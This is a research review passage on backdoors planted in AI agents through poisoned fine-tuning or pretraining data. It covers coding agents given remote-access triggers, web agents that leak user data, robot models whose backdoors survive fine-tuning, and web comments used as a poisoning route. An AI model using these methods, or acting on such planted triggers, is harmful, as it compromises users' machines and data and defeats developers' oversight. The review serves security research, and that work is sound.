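The agent still has the user's request in its prompt after a leak, and it's still on the page it needs. After a redirection, it has left that page. The figures suggest that it rarely finds its way back. It stayed on the user's site in 31% of runs, and if it completed those at the same rate as the leaking agents, it would finish between 4% and 5% of all tasks. That is about what it did, so the redirected runs can have added very few completed tasks. (This assumes that the 5% comes from runs with the trigger present, as the researchers' explanation for the drop implies.)

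Boisvert and colleagues conclude that an attack is more likely to succeed and stay hidden when the attacker's action is compatible with the user's task. The agent's standing instructions may also explain part of the difference in attack success. The sample prompt for the web agent strictly forbids going to addresses that aren't on a given list, so the redirected agent had to break a rule. The leaking agent didn't have to, because the researchers had added an action for sending data to outside addresses, and the prompt has no rule against using it.

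The redirection is also only the first step in replacing a goal. A run counted as a success once the agent went to the attacker's website, where it had no task to complete. The planted robot objects and BEAT's knife are stronger evidence that poisoning can install a whole new task. BadAgent's shopping attack comes closer to this than the redirection does, since the agent goes on to buy the attacker's product.

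A replaced goal is easier to notice than an added action because the user doesn't get what they asked for. Anyone who requests a refund or a flight will check whether it came through, and a company that tracks how many tasks its agents complete will see the number fall. To find an added action, someone has to read the agent's log and recognize that a particular call was not part of the task. This is harder in a setting like τ-Bench, where the agent routinely handles addresses and payment details for legitimate reasons. Similarly, if the trigger happened to appear during reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks, an agent that left the site would lose reward, but one that leaked data and then finished the task would not.

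These agents already fail about 85% of their WebArena tasks, so even a replaced goal may go unnoticed. A failure would stand out much more in an agent that almost always succeeded.

### Coding agents

Coding agents read a project's files, edit them and run commands, often with all of the user's permissions. In November 2026, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reported backdoors in two small open models for coding agents, versions of Qwen3.5 with four and nine billion parameters. The attacker controls all of training and publishes the finished model, as in BEAT. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog the same month that shares three authors with *Kerkoporta*, warned that both poisoned datasets and poisoned models can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine.

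The agent encountered the trigger while looking through a project during its ordinary work. Syros and colleagues tested three harmful responses. One deletes the project's files, which is task disruption. The other two are added actions, in which the agent compromises the machine and then continues its work. None gives the agent a different task. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's command ran and had its intended effect.

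The table shows attack success in five public code repositories not used in training. Each arrow goes from the result at a 25% poisoning rate to the result at 50%. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean records in the original dataset, so poisoned records made up a smaller share of the full training mixture than these percentages.

| Triggered agent's action | Four-billion model | Nine-billion model |
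|---|---|---|
| Delete the project's files | 63.4% → 84.4% | 49.2% → 94.0% |
| Leak the commands run on the machine | 32.7% → 94.8% | 58.4% → 84.1% |
| Give the attacker remote access | 44.3% → 89.7% | 57.9% → 89.0% |

On new tasks of the kind used in training, success was between 86% and 100% at both rates. Only one of the 12 models acted without the trigger, and it did so in only one repository.

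Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents take a more complex attack to backdoor than chat models do. They did not train a chat model for comparison, but relied on earlier work in which fine-tuning on a small number of poisoned samples was usually enough to backdoor one. Their results do show that a backdoor implanted by simple poisoning often failed in unfamiliar code, even when it worked well on familiar tasks, and that implanting it made the models worse programmers.

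This seems to clash with the 100 traces that were enough on τ-Bench. Syros and colleagues started from about 2,400 solved coding tasks, so a rate of 25% means roughly 600 poisoned records, and those produced success rates of only 33% to 63% in new repositories. The gap is most likely due to the tests, because the τ-Bench agents met their trigger in the same shop and the same sort of record as in training. The coding backdoors did nearly as well as the τ-Bench ones on familiar tasks. When Boisvert and colleagues moved their smallest model from the shop to the airline, its backdoor weakened much as the coding ones did, though the backdoor in their seven-billion-parameter model kept most of its strength. The low thresholds are therefore best read as the number of poisoned records an attacker needs when the setting is predictable.

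The loss of coding ability was large enough for a careful user to notice. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects, the four-billion-parameter model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and the nine-billion-parameter model's from 54.3% to 47.4%. Syros and colleagues then briefly trained both models with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The smaller model recovered to 40.9%, and on a second benchmark, which tests work in a command-line terminal, it scored 35.6%, above its original 31.0%. The backdoor survived the extra training, with a success rate of 94.8% before and 96.2% after.

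Syros and colleagues say that this step recovers most or all of the loss. That is true of the smaller model, but the larger one finished at 47.3% on SWE-bench Verified, no better than before the extra training. It shows a recovery only if runs that exceeded the time limit are left out, and a user would count those as failures. The smaller model's gain on the terminal benchmark is measured against the original model, which had no extra training and might have improved as much with it. Still, a publisher could truthfully advertise the backdoored version as better at terminal work, which would give people a reason to download it.

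An attacker who publishes a coding model can't choose which harness, the program that gives the model tools and executes its commands, people will run it in. Syros and colleagues built their poisoned records with Claude Code, then also tested the same models in Pi and Codex CLI. The attack success rate for the smaller model was 97% in Claude Code, 74% in Pi and 37% in Codex CLI. For the larger model, the rates were 91%, 77% and 63%. They think the rates were lowest in Codex CLI because it requires the model to write commands in a different form.

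They could also restrict a backdoor to one harness. Two further models responded to the trigger in 63% and 95% of tests in Claude Code, but never in Pi. Testing a downloaded model in Pi would not have revealed the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

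## Backdoors in published base models that survive users' fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data before using it, and this can erase any backdoor in the model. In BEAT, a small amount of clean fine-tuning completely removed the backdoor from household agents. To reach these developers, an attacker needs a backdoor that survives training the attacker can't see or influence.

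The user's data never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to ignore the trigger. If the backdoor weakens, that is a side effect of weight changes made for other reasons. Let $L_c$ be the model's error on the user's clean data and $L_b$ its error on triggered inputs, measured against the actions the attacker wants. To a first approximation, one fine-tuning step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $L_b$ by

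$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta \sum_i \nabla_i L_b \cdot \nabla_i L_c,$$

where $\nabla_i$ is the gradient for one part of the network, such as the part that processes images. The backdoor weakens when $\Delta L_b$ is positive. It hardly changes if the learning rate is low, if the clean data leaves the model little to learn, or if the backdoor depends on parts that clean training barely moves. Like the earlier calculation with gradients, this is only a rough guide.

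### The parts of a robot model that stay put

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026; a different team from GoBA's) introduces INFUSE, an attack that puts the backdoor in the parts of a robot model that fine-tuning changes least. The attacker controls the model until its release but has no access to the user's data or training.

The researchers compared models before and after clean fine-tuning on several LIBERO suites and on recordings from a real robot to find out which parts change. They measured how much each part's weights changed, both on average and with extra emphasis on the weights that most affect the error. They also measured how much each part's internal activity changed on the same inputs.

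Fine-tuning barely changed the part that processes images, the layer that passes on its results or the language model. It changed the weights 100 to 1,000 times as much in the action head, which turns the network's internal features into movements, and in the layer that takes in the robot's joint positions. This makes sense if a model that can already recognise a bowl mostly has to learn how to move in the new task.

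INFUSE trains only the model's stable parts on a mixture of clean and poisoned demonstrations. The trigger is an everyday object, such as a blue mug, and the poisoned demonstrations show complete, physically plausible movements.

### Results after clean fine-tuning

In the main tests, Zhou, Wei and colleagues planted the backdoor using LIBERO-90, a separate set of 90 tasks, and then fine-tuned the model on clean demonstrations from the four usual suites. They also tested SpatialVLA in the SimplerEnv simulator and OpenVLA on a real Franka arm. The table shows averages after clean fine-tuning, in per cent. The last two columns use BadVLA's attack success formula.

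| Test | Clean model, user's task | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger present | INFUSE, attack score | BadVLA, attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4 | 95.0 | 3.1 | 95.3 | 31.7 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8 | 90.7 | 8.2 | 85.9 | 45.2 |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.7 | 40.8 | 0.7 | 91.7 | 39.4 |
| OpenVLA, real arm | 29.3 | 28.3 | 5.3 | 79.8 | 36.6 |

On LIBERO's Spatial suite, the clean OpenVLA model completed the user's task in 96.9% of runs without the trigger object and 96.2% with it. The INFUSE model completed 95.6% without it and 2.0% with it. The score is therefore

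$$\left(1 - \frac{2.0}{96.2}\right)\cdot\frac{95.6}{96.9} = 0.979 \times 0.987 = 96.6\%.$$

Since both factors are relative to the clean model's results, the attack can score high even on a robot that usually fails anyway. In one SimplerEnv task, putting a spoon on a towel, the clean model succeeded in only 16.7% of runs. The INFUSE model succeeded in 14.6% without the trigger and 1.0% with it, which gives a score of 82.1%. Three of the four SimplerEnv tasks had clean success rates below 30%. On the real arm, where the score was 79.8%, the trigger reduced average success from 28.3% to 5.3%. The trigger clearly had an effect, but these tests are weaker evidence than the LIBERO tests of how the attack would affect a robot that works reliably.

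INFUSE also lowered π0.5's clean success rate by about six percentage points, compared with one or two in the other tests, though few users would have a clean version of the model to check against.

### Does the location explain it?

Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested whether the choice of parts mattered by training two more OpenVLA models on poisoned data. After clean fine-tuning, the attack scored 42.2% if they had trained the whole network and 10.8% if they had trained only the parts that change a lot, compared with the 95.3% in the table for training only the stable parts.

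Even 10.8% overstates how much of the backdoor's effect remained. On the Object suite, that model completed the user's task in 77.5% of runs with the trigger and 76.0% without it, so the trigger did not reduce task completion. The formula still gives a score of 15.3% because it counts part of the model's general weakness as attacker success.

The comparison strongly supports putting the backdoor in the stable parts, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning erased the backdoors placed elsewhere, because all of these scores are from after fine-tuning. An action head receives only features that other parts compute from the camera image, so it may have learned the trigger poorly in the first place.

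BadVLA complicates the explanation further. Its backdoor is in the layer that passes visual features to the language model, one of the parts that INFUSE found to be stable. If location were enough, BadVLA should have lasted better than 31.7%. INFUSE may last better because it also trains the language model on specific movements to make, whereas BadVLA only makes the triggered features unfamiliar.

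*BadVLA* itself reports much better survival. After being planted with one LIBERO suite, the backdoor scored between 71% and 100% when the model was fine-tuned on another. The image-processing part of the model was frozen while its normal skills were restored. The paper doesn't specify whether that part also stayed frozen during the later fine-tuning. If it did, the fine-tuning could not have overwritten the backdoor. Zhou, Wei and colleagues criticise BadVLA for assuming that the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning. INFUSE's comparison is probably the better guide to what would happen if a user trained every part of the model, which is a harder test.

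In one version of their attack, Chen and colleagues keep the backdoor in individual weights that normal tasks hardly use. They reason that later clean training would mostly update other weights.

### Simple defenses against INFUSE

The INFUSE team tried three defenses on the fine-tuned OpenVLA models, and none weakened the attack much. The attack score was 95.3% without a defense, 87.5% with heavy compression of the camera images, 91.5% with random noise, and 90.4% after resetting a fifth of the network's modules. Success on tasks without the trigger stayed above 90% throughout.

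Compression and noise can destroy a trigger made of fine pixel patterns, but a trigger object such as a blue mug remains recognizable in a poor image. Resetting modules can help only if it includes the ones that hold the backdoor. Zhou, Wei and colleagues suggest that future defenses could look for parts that change unusually little during fine-tuning. This may be difficult because, in their own measurements, the same parts also change little in a clean model. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a defense against both BadVLA and INFUSE that works while the robot is running.

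### Lasting failure and lasting goals

INFUSE's poisoned demonstrations contain movements the attacker chose, but the score measures only whether the robot fails the user's task. In the physical example, the robot has to knock over a water bottle and fails when the mug is present. The experiment therefore shows that the backdoor can still disrupt the user's task after fine-tuning, but not whether the robot still performs the attacker's movements.

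After clean fine-tuning, the trigger may still derail the user's task without producing the movements the attacker trained. Clean fine-tuning changes the action head a great deal, and the action head determines what movement follows from the features that the trigger produces. In a comparison of the arm's paths, fine-tuning partly corrected the backdoored robot's deviation but left it noticeable. That is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers did not test it.

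The November 2026 study of backdoors at a 1% poisoning rate provides more direct evidence about goals. Huang and colleagues gave one of their backdoored OpenVLA-OFT models further training on clean data only, then checked whether it still completed the attacker's whole task on LIBERO's Spatial suite:

| Clean training steps | User's task, no trigger | Attacker's task, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
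| 0 | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| 5,000 | 90.2% | 73.4% |

Goal replacement can therefore survive clean fine-tuning, at least in one model on one suite. Some of the decline may have a cause other than a weaker backdoor. Performance on the user's tasks also fell, and Huang and colleagues think the extra training probably made the robot worse at handling objects in general.

Unlike INFUSE, this attack merges the backdoor into the same weights that control normal behaviour. Huang and colleagues think this helps the backdoor last, because there is no separate component to remove. This seems to conflict with INFUSE's finding that a backdoor spread through the whole network mostly faded. The clean training may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues' model was already good at the suite's tasks when that training began, so it had little left to learn, while the INFUSE models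 had to adapt to new suites. Fine-tuning the backdoored model on new tasks would show whether the attacker's goal is as durable as it appears here.

### Software agents that kept leaking

*Malice in Agentland* covers the same threat for software agents. Boisvert and colleagues took agents they had already backdoored by poisoning their training data and continued training them on clean data, as a user might do with a published base model.

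On τ-Bench, shop agents trained on 50% poisoned data were fine-tuned on clean data to work for an airline. Each clean set had 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 samples, of which 70 were airline conversations and the rest were general examples of tool use. Attack success stayed above 90% on 25 airline test tasks. On WebArena, a model trained on 25% poisoned data was trained further on the same public dataset with the poisoned samples removed, and it still leaked data in every triggered test.

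The τ-Bench result is hard to reconcile with an earlier result for the three-billion-parameter model. Before any clean training, that model leaked data in only 55% of airline tests, so a rate above 90% afterward would mean that clean training strengthened its backdoor. That could happen if learning the airline job also made the agent better at carrying out the leak, but Boisvert and colleagues don't discuss this. The seven-billion-parameter model started at 98%, so its result is easier to interpret.

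They also tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute, freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. After 500 or 1,000 clean samples, the seven-billion-parameter model still leaked data in every triggered test. The frozen weights keep whatever the attacker put there, and clean data doesn't train the additional weights to counteract it.

Poisoning rates of 25% and 50% are realistic for an attacker who trains and publishes the whole model, but these tests don't show whether a backdoor planted at a rate of 1% or 2% would survive fine-tuning equally well.

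A backdoor can survive reinforcement learning on clean tasks even without very heavy poisoning. In a separate experiment, Boisvert and colleagues took the τ-Bench agent poisoned at a 5% rate and trained it on 200 clean shop tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. Over three passes through the tasks, its success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. As with the coding agents in *Kerkoporta*, the extra training improved the model's ordinary work and left the backdoor in place.

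### Why some backdoors faded and others didn't

The high poisoning rates can't fully explain why the software backdoors lasted, because BEAT's training mixture was about as heavily poisoned and its backdoor still disappeared.

The clean training in *Malice in Agentland* was also gentle, for a different reason on each benchmark. For full fine-tuning on τ-Bench, the learning rate was a tenth of the one used to plant the backdoor, so each step moved the weights less. On WebArena the learning rates were similar, but the model had already seen the clean data. The formula suggests that reusing data is a weak defense, because a model that has already learned most of a dataset makes small errors on it, so training on it again changes the weights little. Unfamiliar data might have disturbed the backdoor more. Boisvert and colleagues consider the reuse a strong defense, though, because the examples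 are verified and come from the original source.

The robots had much more to learn. In *BadVLA*'s tests, a model trained on one LIBERO suite completed none of the tasks in the other three until it had more training. Adapting a robot model can also mean largely relearning how to turn features into movements, whereas a software agent writes its actions as text before and after fine-tuning, usually in a similar form. (BEAT's agents write text too, so this can't explain why their backdoor vanished.)

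A backdoor that requires more complex behavior may also be less likely to survive fine-tuning. A software agent counts as compromised if it makes one particular tool call at any point in a task, whereas BEAT's agent has to notice an object, switch plans and carry out several steps in order. Clean training can break any of these.

No experiment has varied the learning rate, the amount of clean data and the unfamiliarity of that data separately. The most useful test would start from a single backdoored agent and change one of them at a time. Without such a test, a developer can't assume that fine-tuning has removed a backdoor, or that a backdoor that survived one round of fine-tuning would survive a longer one.

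### Has anyone found one on a public hub?

Security researchers have repeatedly found malicious models on Hugging Face, the best-known model-sharing site, but the confirmed cases involve ordinary malware inside a model's files. A heise online news report, *Hugging Face*, describes models that gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded them. The attackers had abused Pickle, a common format for storing Python data that can also run code. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) describes two files presented as model weights. Loading either one ran commands that collected information about the computer, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers.

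Malware hidden in a model file acts when someone loads the file, whatever the model has learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also distinguishes tampering with a model's code from poisoning its weights. Malware scanners can look for malicious code, and a file format that can't contain code would prevent it. Neither measure helps against a learned backdoor, which, like the model's legitimate skills, consists only of numbers in the weights.

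As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of a criminal or a government planting a learned backdoor in a model on a public hub. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, states that hidden, trigger-dependent behaviour has already happened "in the wild". It cites PoisonGPT, an altered model that gave false information and looked like the genuine one on a public hub. But PoisonGPT was a demonstration that someone could upload such a model, not evidence that criminals had done so.

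*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents the scanner that Microsoft announced, which was built partly to catch backdoored models uploaded to open repositories. The paper notes that training is expensive, so people reuse each other's models, and one compromised model can affect many users. But the researchers tested the scanner on models they had backdoored themselves, so the results don't show how common backdoored models are.

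The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that public models are free of backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally in almost every test, and a user who saw it misbehave might assume it was an ordinary error. Even a suspicious pattern of failures is hard to interpret, because odd wording can also confuse a model that nobody has tampered with. To confirm an attack, an investigator would need to find the trigger and show that someone had trained the response deliberately, and the published weights alone may not be enough to establish intent.

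## Backdoors planted in the pretraining text of a command-line agent

Unlike an attacker who trains and publishes a backdoored model, one who can only post text on the public web depends on a developer collecting that text for pretraining and cannot control what the developer does afterwards. The backdoor has to survive every later stage of training, including the stages that teach the model to act as an agent. If it does, it could affect everyone who builds on that model. Researchers tested this idea on chat models before they tried it on agents.

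### Poison that outlasts chat training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Poisoned chats between a user and an assistant made up 0.1% of the tokens. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data.

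The researchers tried four attacks. Three used a trigger, one to make the model produce gibberish, one to make it repeat its own prompt (which may contain private instructions), and one to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another, or a false claim over a true one. After post-training, triggered models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, and this attack still worked when poison made up only 0.001% of the data. The prompt-repeating and favouritism attacks also had measurable effects. The attack on harmful requests did not make models less safe than unpoisoned ones, although the trigger often made their text incoherent.

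Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents. They trained models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. With 250 poisoned documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, and with 100 none did. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. If this holds more widely, poisoning a model doesn't get harder as training datasets grow.

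However, they measured the gibberish backdoor before any post-training. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers. Attack success fell almost to zero. In this test and in Zhang and colleagues' attack on harmful requests, the clean training directly countered the planted behaviour. Ordinary chat training doesn't target gibberish produced after a rare string, which may be why that backdoor lasts.

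Souly and colleagues left backdoors in agents to future work, along with the question of whether more complex behaviour needs more poison.

### From a web page to a training corpus

All of these researchers put the poison straight into the training data. A real attacker would have to get it there through the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would end up in a pretraining corpus. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several open corpora, and multiplied three probabilities:

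$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

About 0.13% of pages could carry an attacker's comment into the corpus. For comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus whose filters the study used. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the same figures imply only about 6,300 comments.

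The real number is probably higher, because Graf and colleagues simulated the comments by replacing existing ones in saved pages, where no moderator or spam filter could block them. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route, because their text doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers save.

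Hostile text on the live web can also get into a real pretraining corpus. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use against the crawlers that collect training data. Some of these tools trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and one serves text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a filtered corpus that developers use for pretraining. The tools are meant to waste crawlers' time or make models worse, and none of the output was a backdoor. A single page is also far less than any of the experiments needed.

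### Building an agent from poisoned text

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues, a team that included several of the researchers behind the chat experiments, extended those experiments to agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with poison making up at most 0.1% of the tokens. They then trained each model on clean data to be a command-line agent, which reads a request and writes a command for the computer to run.

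That clean training had three stages. Supervised fine-tuning used about 135,000 examples, half on terminal commands and half general, plus about 15,000 safety examples. Preference training used about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe chat answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks whose results a program could check. The attacker knows none of these details, not even the format of the requests the agent will receive.

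When the trigger appears, the backdoored agent writes a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The command is always essentially the same, but the attacker can change the script on the server, even long after the model is released.

Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if this command appeared anywhere in the agent's output. They didn't run the commands, but a second language model judged that 98.5% of a sample from one version of the attack and 93.7% from another would have worked. Syros and colleagues used a stricter test for their coding agents, requiring the command to run and have its intended effect. Hu and colleagues' scoring also ignores whether the agent did what the user asked, so the results don't show whether the command was added to the user's task or replaced it.

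### Showing the behaviour or stating it as a fact

The team compared two kinds of poison. The first kind demonstrates the behaviour, as in Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiments. Each document is an invented conversation in which the trigger appears in the user's turn and the assistant responds with the attacker's command. The second kind is ordinary technical prose that states as established fact that the trigger calls for the command, without showing an agent doing anything. These documents cover many technical topics in many styles, so the connection between trigger and command is the main thing they share.

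The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter agent, pretrained on data in which 0.1% of tokens were poisoned, wrote the attacker's command after all three stages of clean training. Each figure is the percentage of triggered requests for which the agent wrote the command at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three training runs.

| Kind of poison | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
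| States the behaviour as a fact | 92.7 | 10.5 |
| Demonstrates the behaviour | 3.2 | 0.0 |

The statements worked better than the demonstrations, even though the demonstrations look more like the situation in which the agent will have to act. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding in a chat, which clean post-training then overwrites with thousands of chats in which the assistant responds normally. A statement teaches something more like a belief about what the trigger means. Post-training shows the model how to act on what it knows but doesn't correct that belief, so the agent may later act on it in a format that the poison never contained.

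Other work supports the first step of this argument, that a model can act on something it has only read about. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about an AI model that games its reward, meaning that it scores well without doing what the user wanted. The documents contained no examples of this behaviour. In the largest model of one series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Documents with similar vocabulary that described the AI as never doing this lowered the rate to 3.5%, so the difference came from what the documents claimed, not from the mere mention of the subject. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that training on invented documents often gives a model genuine beliefs.

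The second step, that beliefs survive clean training better than habits, is less certain. In the reward-gaming experiments, realistic post-training removed almost all of the most harmful effects and left weaker ones. The command-line experiment also doesn't show that clean training erased what the models learned from demonstrations. The researchers tested each base model in the agent's final chat format, which it hadn't learned yet, and attacks with demonstrations succeeded on at most 0.3% of requests on average. The base models may have learned the demonstrated behaviour and later lost it, or may never have learned it in a form that could carry over to another format. Testing them in the formats used in the poison would help settle which happened.

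Variety may also have mattered. Both kinds of poison covered the same number of topics, but the statements came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, which allows 500,000 combinations of topic and style for the statements and 200,000 for the demonstrations. Demonstrations are also not always weak, since models trained on poisoned chats in the 2024 experiments still produced gibberish after post-training.

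Removing the chat format is also not enough to make poison last. Graf and colleagues trained models on poison that favoured one company over another, either with or without labels marking the text as a chat. Before post-training, both versions shifted the preferences of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18 or 19 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, 2.6 points of the shift remained with the chat labels and none without them. The unlabelled poison still consisted of questions and answers, so the experiment didn't directly test poison written as statements. It does suggest that persistence depends on what the text teaches, not only on whether it looks like normal prose.

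### Triggers that occur by themselves

The rare trigger is a string of unusual characters that doesn't occur in normal text. The attacker has to put it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a message that a user pastes into a request. The ordinary trigger is any file path that contains the name of a particular company. Such paths are likely to exist on that company's own computers, so an employee could activate the backdoor by asking for help with a file, even if the attacker has no access to the machine and no way of sending text to the agent. Filtering this trigger out of requests would be impractical, because people need to refer to their own files.

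A few of the earlier backdoors worked similarly. For instance, a normal request for shoes triggered the one in Yang and colleagues' shopping agent. But that attacker poisoned fine-tuning traces, whereas here the model has to learn the trigger from pretraining data that also contains 100 billion tokens of unrelated text.

The agents learned the general pattern, not just a list of paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the attacker's command at least once for 92.2% of requests with paths from the poisoned documents and 92.0% of requests with paths it had never seen.

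The large gap between the ordinary trigger and the rare one is harder to interpret, because Hu and colleagues tested them with different kinds of request. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set something up on a computer, where downloading and running a script is a plausible response. In one published example, the user asks for a remote setup script. The rare trigger appeared alongside unrelated tasks, such as checking when files had last changed, and the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. An agent with the rare trigger therefore had to write a command that made no sense for the task, while an agent with the ordinary trigger often only had to choose the attacker's script for a job that might involve a script anyway. Swapping the two sets of requests would show how much of the gap comes from the triggers.

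Models pretrained without poison never wrote the attacker's command, even when the trigger was present, so the poison clearly caused the behaviour. After post-training, the poisoned models never wrote it on 300 standard terminal requests. On the tasks used for the rare trigger, but with the trigger removed, they wrote it in at most 0.06% of tries. At most 1.0% of these requests produced the command at least once in 32 tries, which is the fairer figure to compare with 10.5%. But the ordinary trigger had no matching control, such as the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, so the agent may respond to that one company's paths or to a broader class of setup requests. A broader response would put more users at risk but would also make the backdoor easier to discover.

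Testing the agents' normal abilities would not have exposed the backdoor. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. After reinforcement learning, the models poisoned with statements began the command correctly in 67.2% of standard terminal tasks and matched the reference command exactly in 11.5%. The clean model scored 64.6% and 11.9%. Exact matching is a strict test, since different commands can do the same job, but the agents still had only modest ability.

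### One hit in 32 tries

The researchers gave the agent each triggered request 32 times, with some randomness in its answers, and counted the request as a success if the attacker's command appeared at least once. The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of requests that succeeded by this measure, not how often the agent obeys the trigger on a single try. Their appendix also gives the share of single tries that succeeded. The table compares the two measures for poison that states the behaviour as a fact, after all of the clean training. All figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

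| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

For the largest agent, the ordinary trigger therefore works about half the time and the rare trigger about once in 55 tries. With demonstrations, the ordinary trigger worked in 0.1% of single tries. Single tries are also closer to what most other studies of backdoored agents measure.

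Hu and colleagues chose the 32-try measure because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is a sensible reason, but the test repeats the same request 32 times, whereas 32 users would mostly make different requests. If an agent writes the command in a share $q$ of single tries, the chance of at least one hit in 32 requests chosen at random is

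$$1-(1-q)^{32}.$$

For the rare trigger, with $q = 0.018$, this is 44%, about four times the reported 10.5%. The reported figure is lower because most requests never produced the command, while those that did produced it in about 17% of tries. The 32-try figure is therefore higher than the risk to one person making one request, but lower than the chance that at least one of 32 people gets the attacker's script.

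The results behind these averages also varied widely between training runs. For the 4-billion-parameter agent, the single-try rate ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% with the ordinary trigger and from 0.2% to 4.0% with the rare one. With 1.7 billion parameters and the ordinary trigger, one run reached 24.4% on the 32-try measure and another reached 83.5%. The runs used the same recipe with different random seeds, so an attacker would have little idea in advance how well the backdoor would work.

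### What each stage of clean training did

The next table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model at different points in training. The poison again states the behaviour as a fact, and success again means at least one hit in 32 tries.

| Trigger | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
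| Rare | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The backdoor became much more effective during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of clean training. A newly pretrained model can continue a piece of text but doesn't reliably answer requests. Fine-tuning trains it to answer them with commands, which can then include the attacker's. A developer who tested the base model for this backdoor might find little and wrongly conclude that the finished agent would be safe. The results varied between base models, however. With the ordinary trigger, the attack already succeeded on 85.0% of requests in one of the three and on only 1.3% in another.

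The later stages had little effect on the backdoor, but they were a weak test of its persistence. Preference training on the largest model took 25 minutes at a very low learning rate, so it probably didn't change the weights much. Its examples covered safe chat answers, and the reinforcement learning used 200 single-command tasks. Neither stage appears to have specifically taught the agent to avoid running scripts from unknown addresses. In the earlier experiments on chat models, the backdoors that disappeared were those that clean training directly opposed. Training an agent to refuse unfamiliar downloads might weaken this backdoor in the same way, but Hu and colleagues didn't try it.

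### Larger models

Attack success rose with model size for both triggers when the poison stated the behaviour as a fact. The researchers suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training. They expect leading AI companies' models, which are far larger than any they tested, to be at least as vulnerable, but say this still needs to be confirmed.

Earlier evidence on model size is mixed. In the 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that made them repeat their prompts, but saw no clear pattern for the other three attacks. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept less of the poisoning's effect after fine-tuning. At a 0.1% poisoning rate with chat labels, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift in its preferences, and one with 1.3 billion kept about 14%.

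The two results may differ because the planted behaviours differ. A preference between companies has no trigger and affects answers to ordinary questions, so general chat training has more opportunity to change it than to change a backdoor whose rare trigger string never appears in clean training. The poison was also less varied in Graf and colleagues' experiments, each of which repeated only 40 short texts many times. No experiment has varied these factors separately, so it's too early to conclude that larger models keep pretraining poison better in general.

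### Fewer documents

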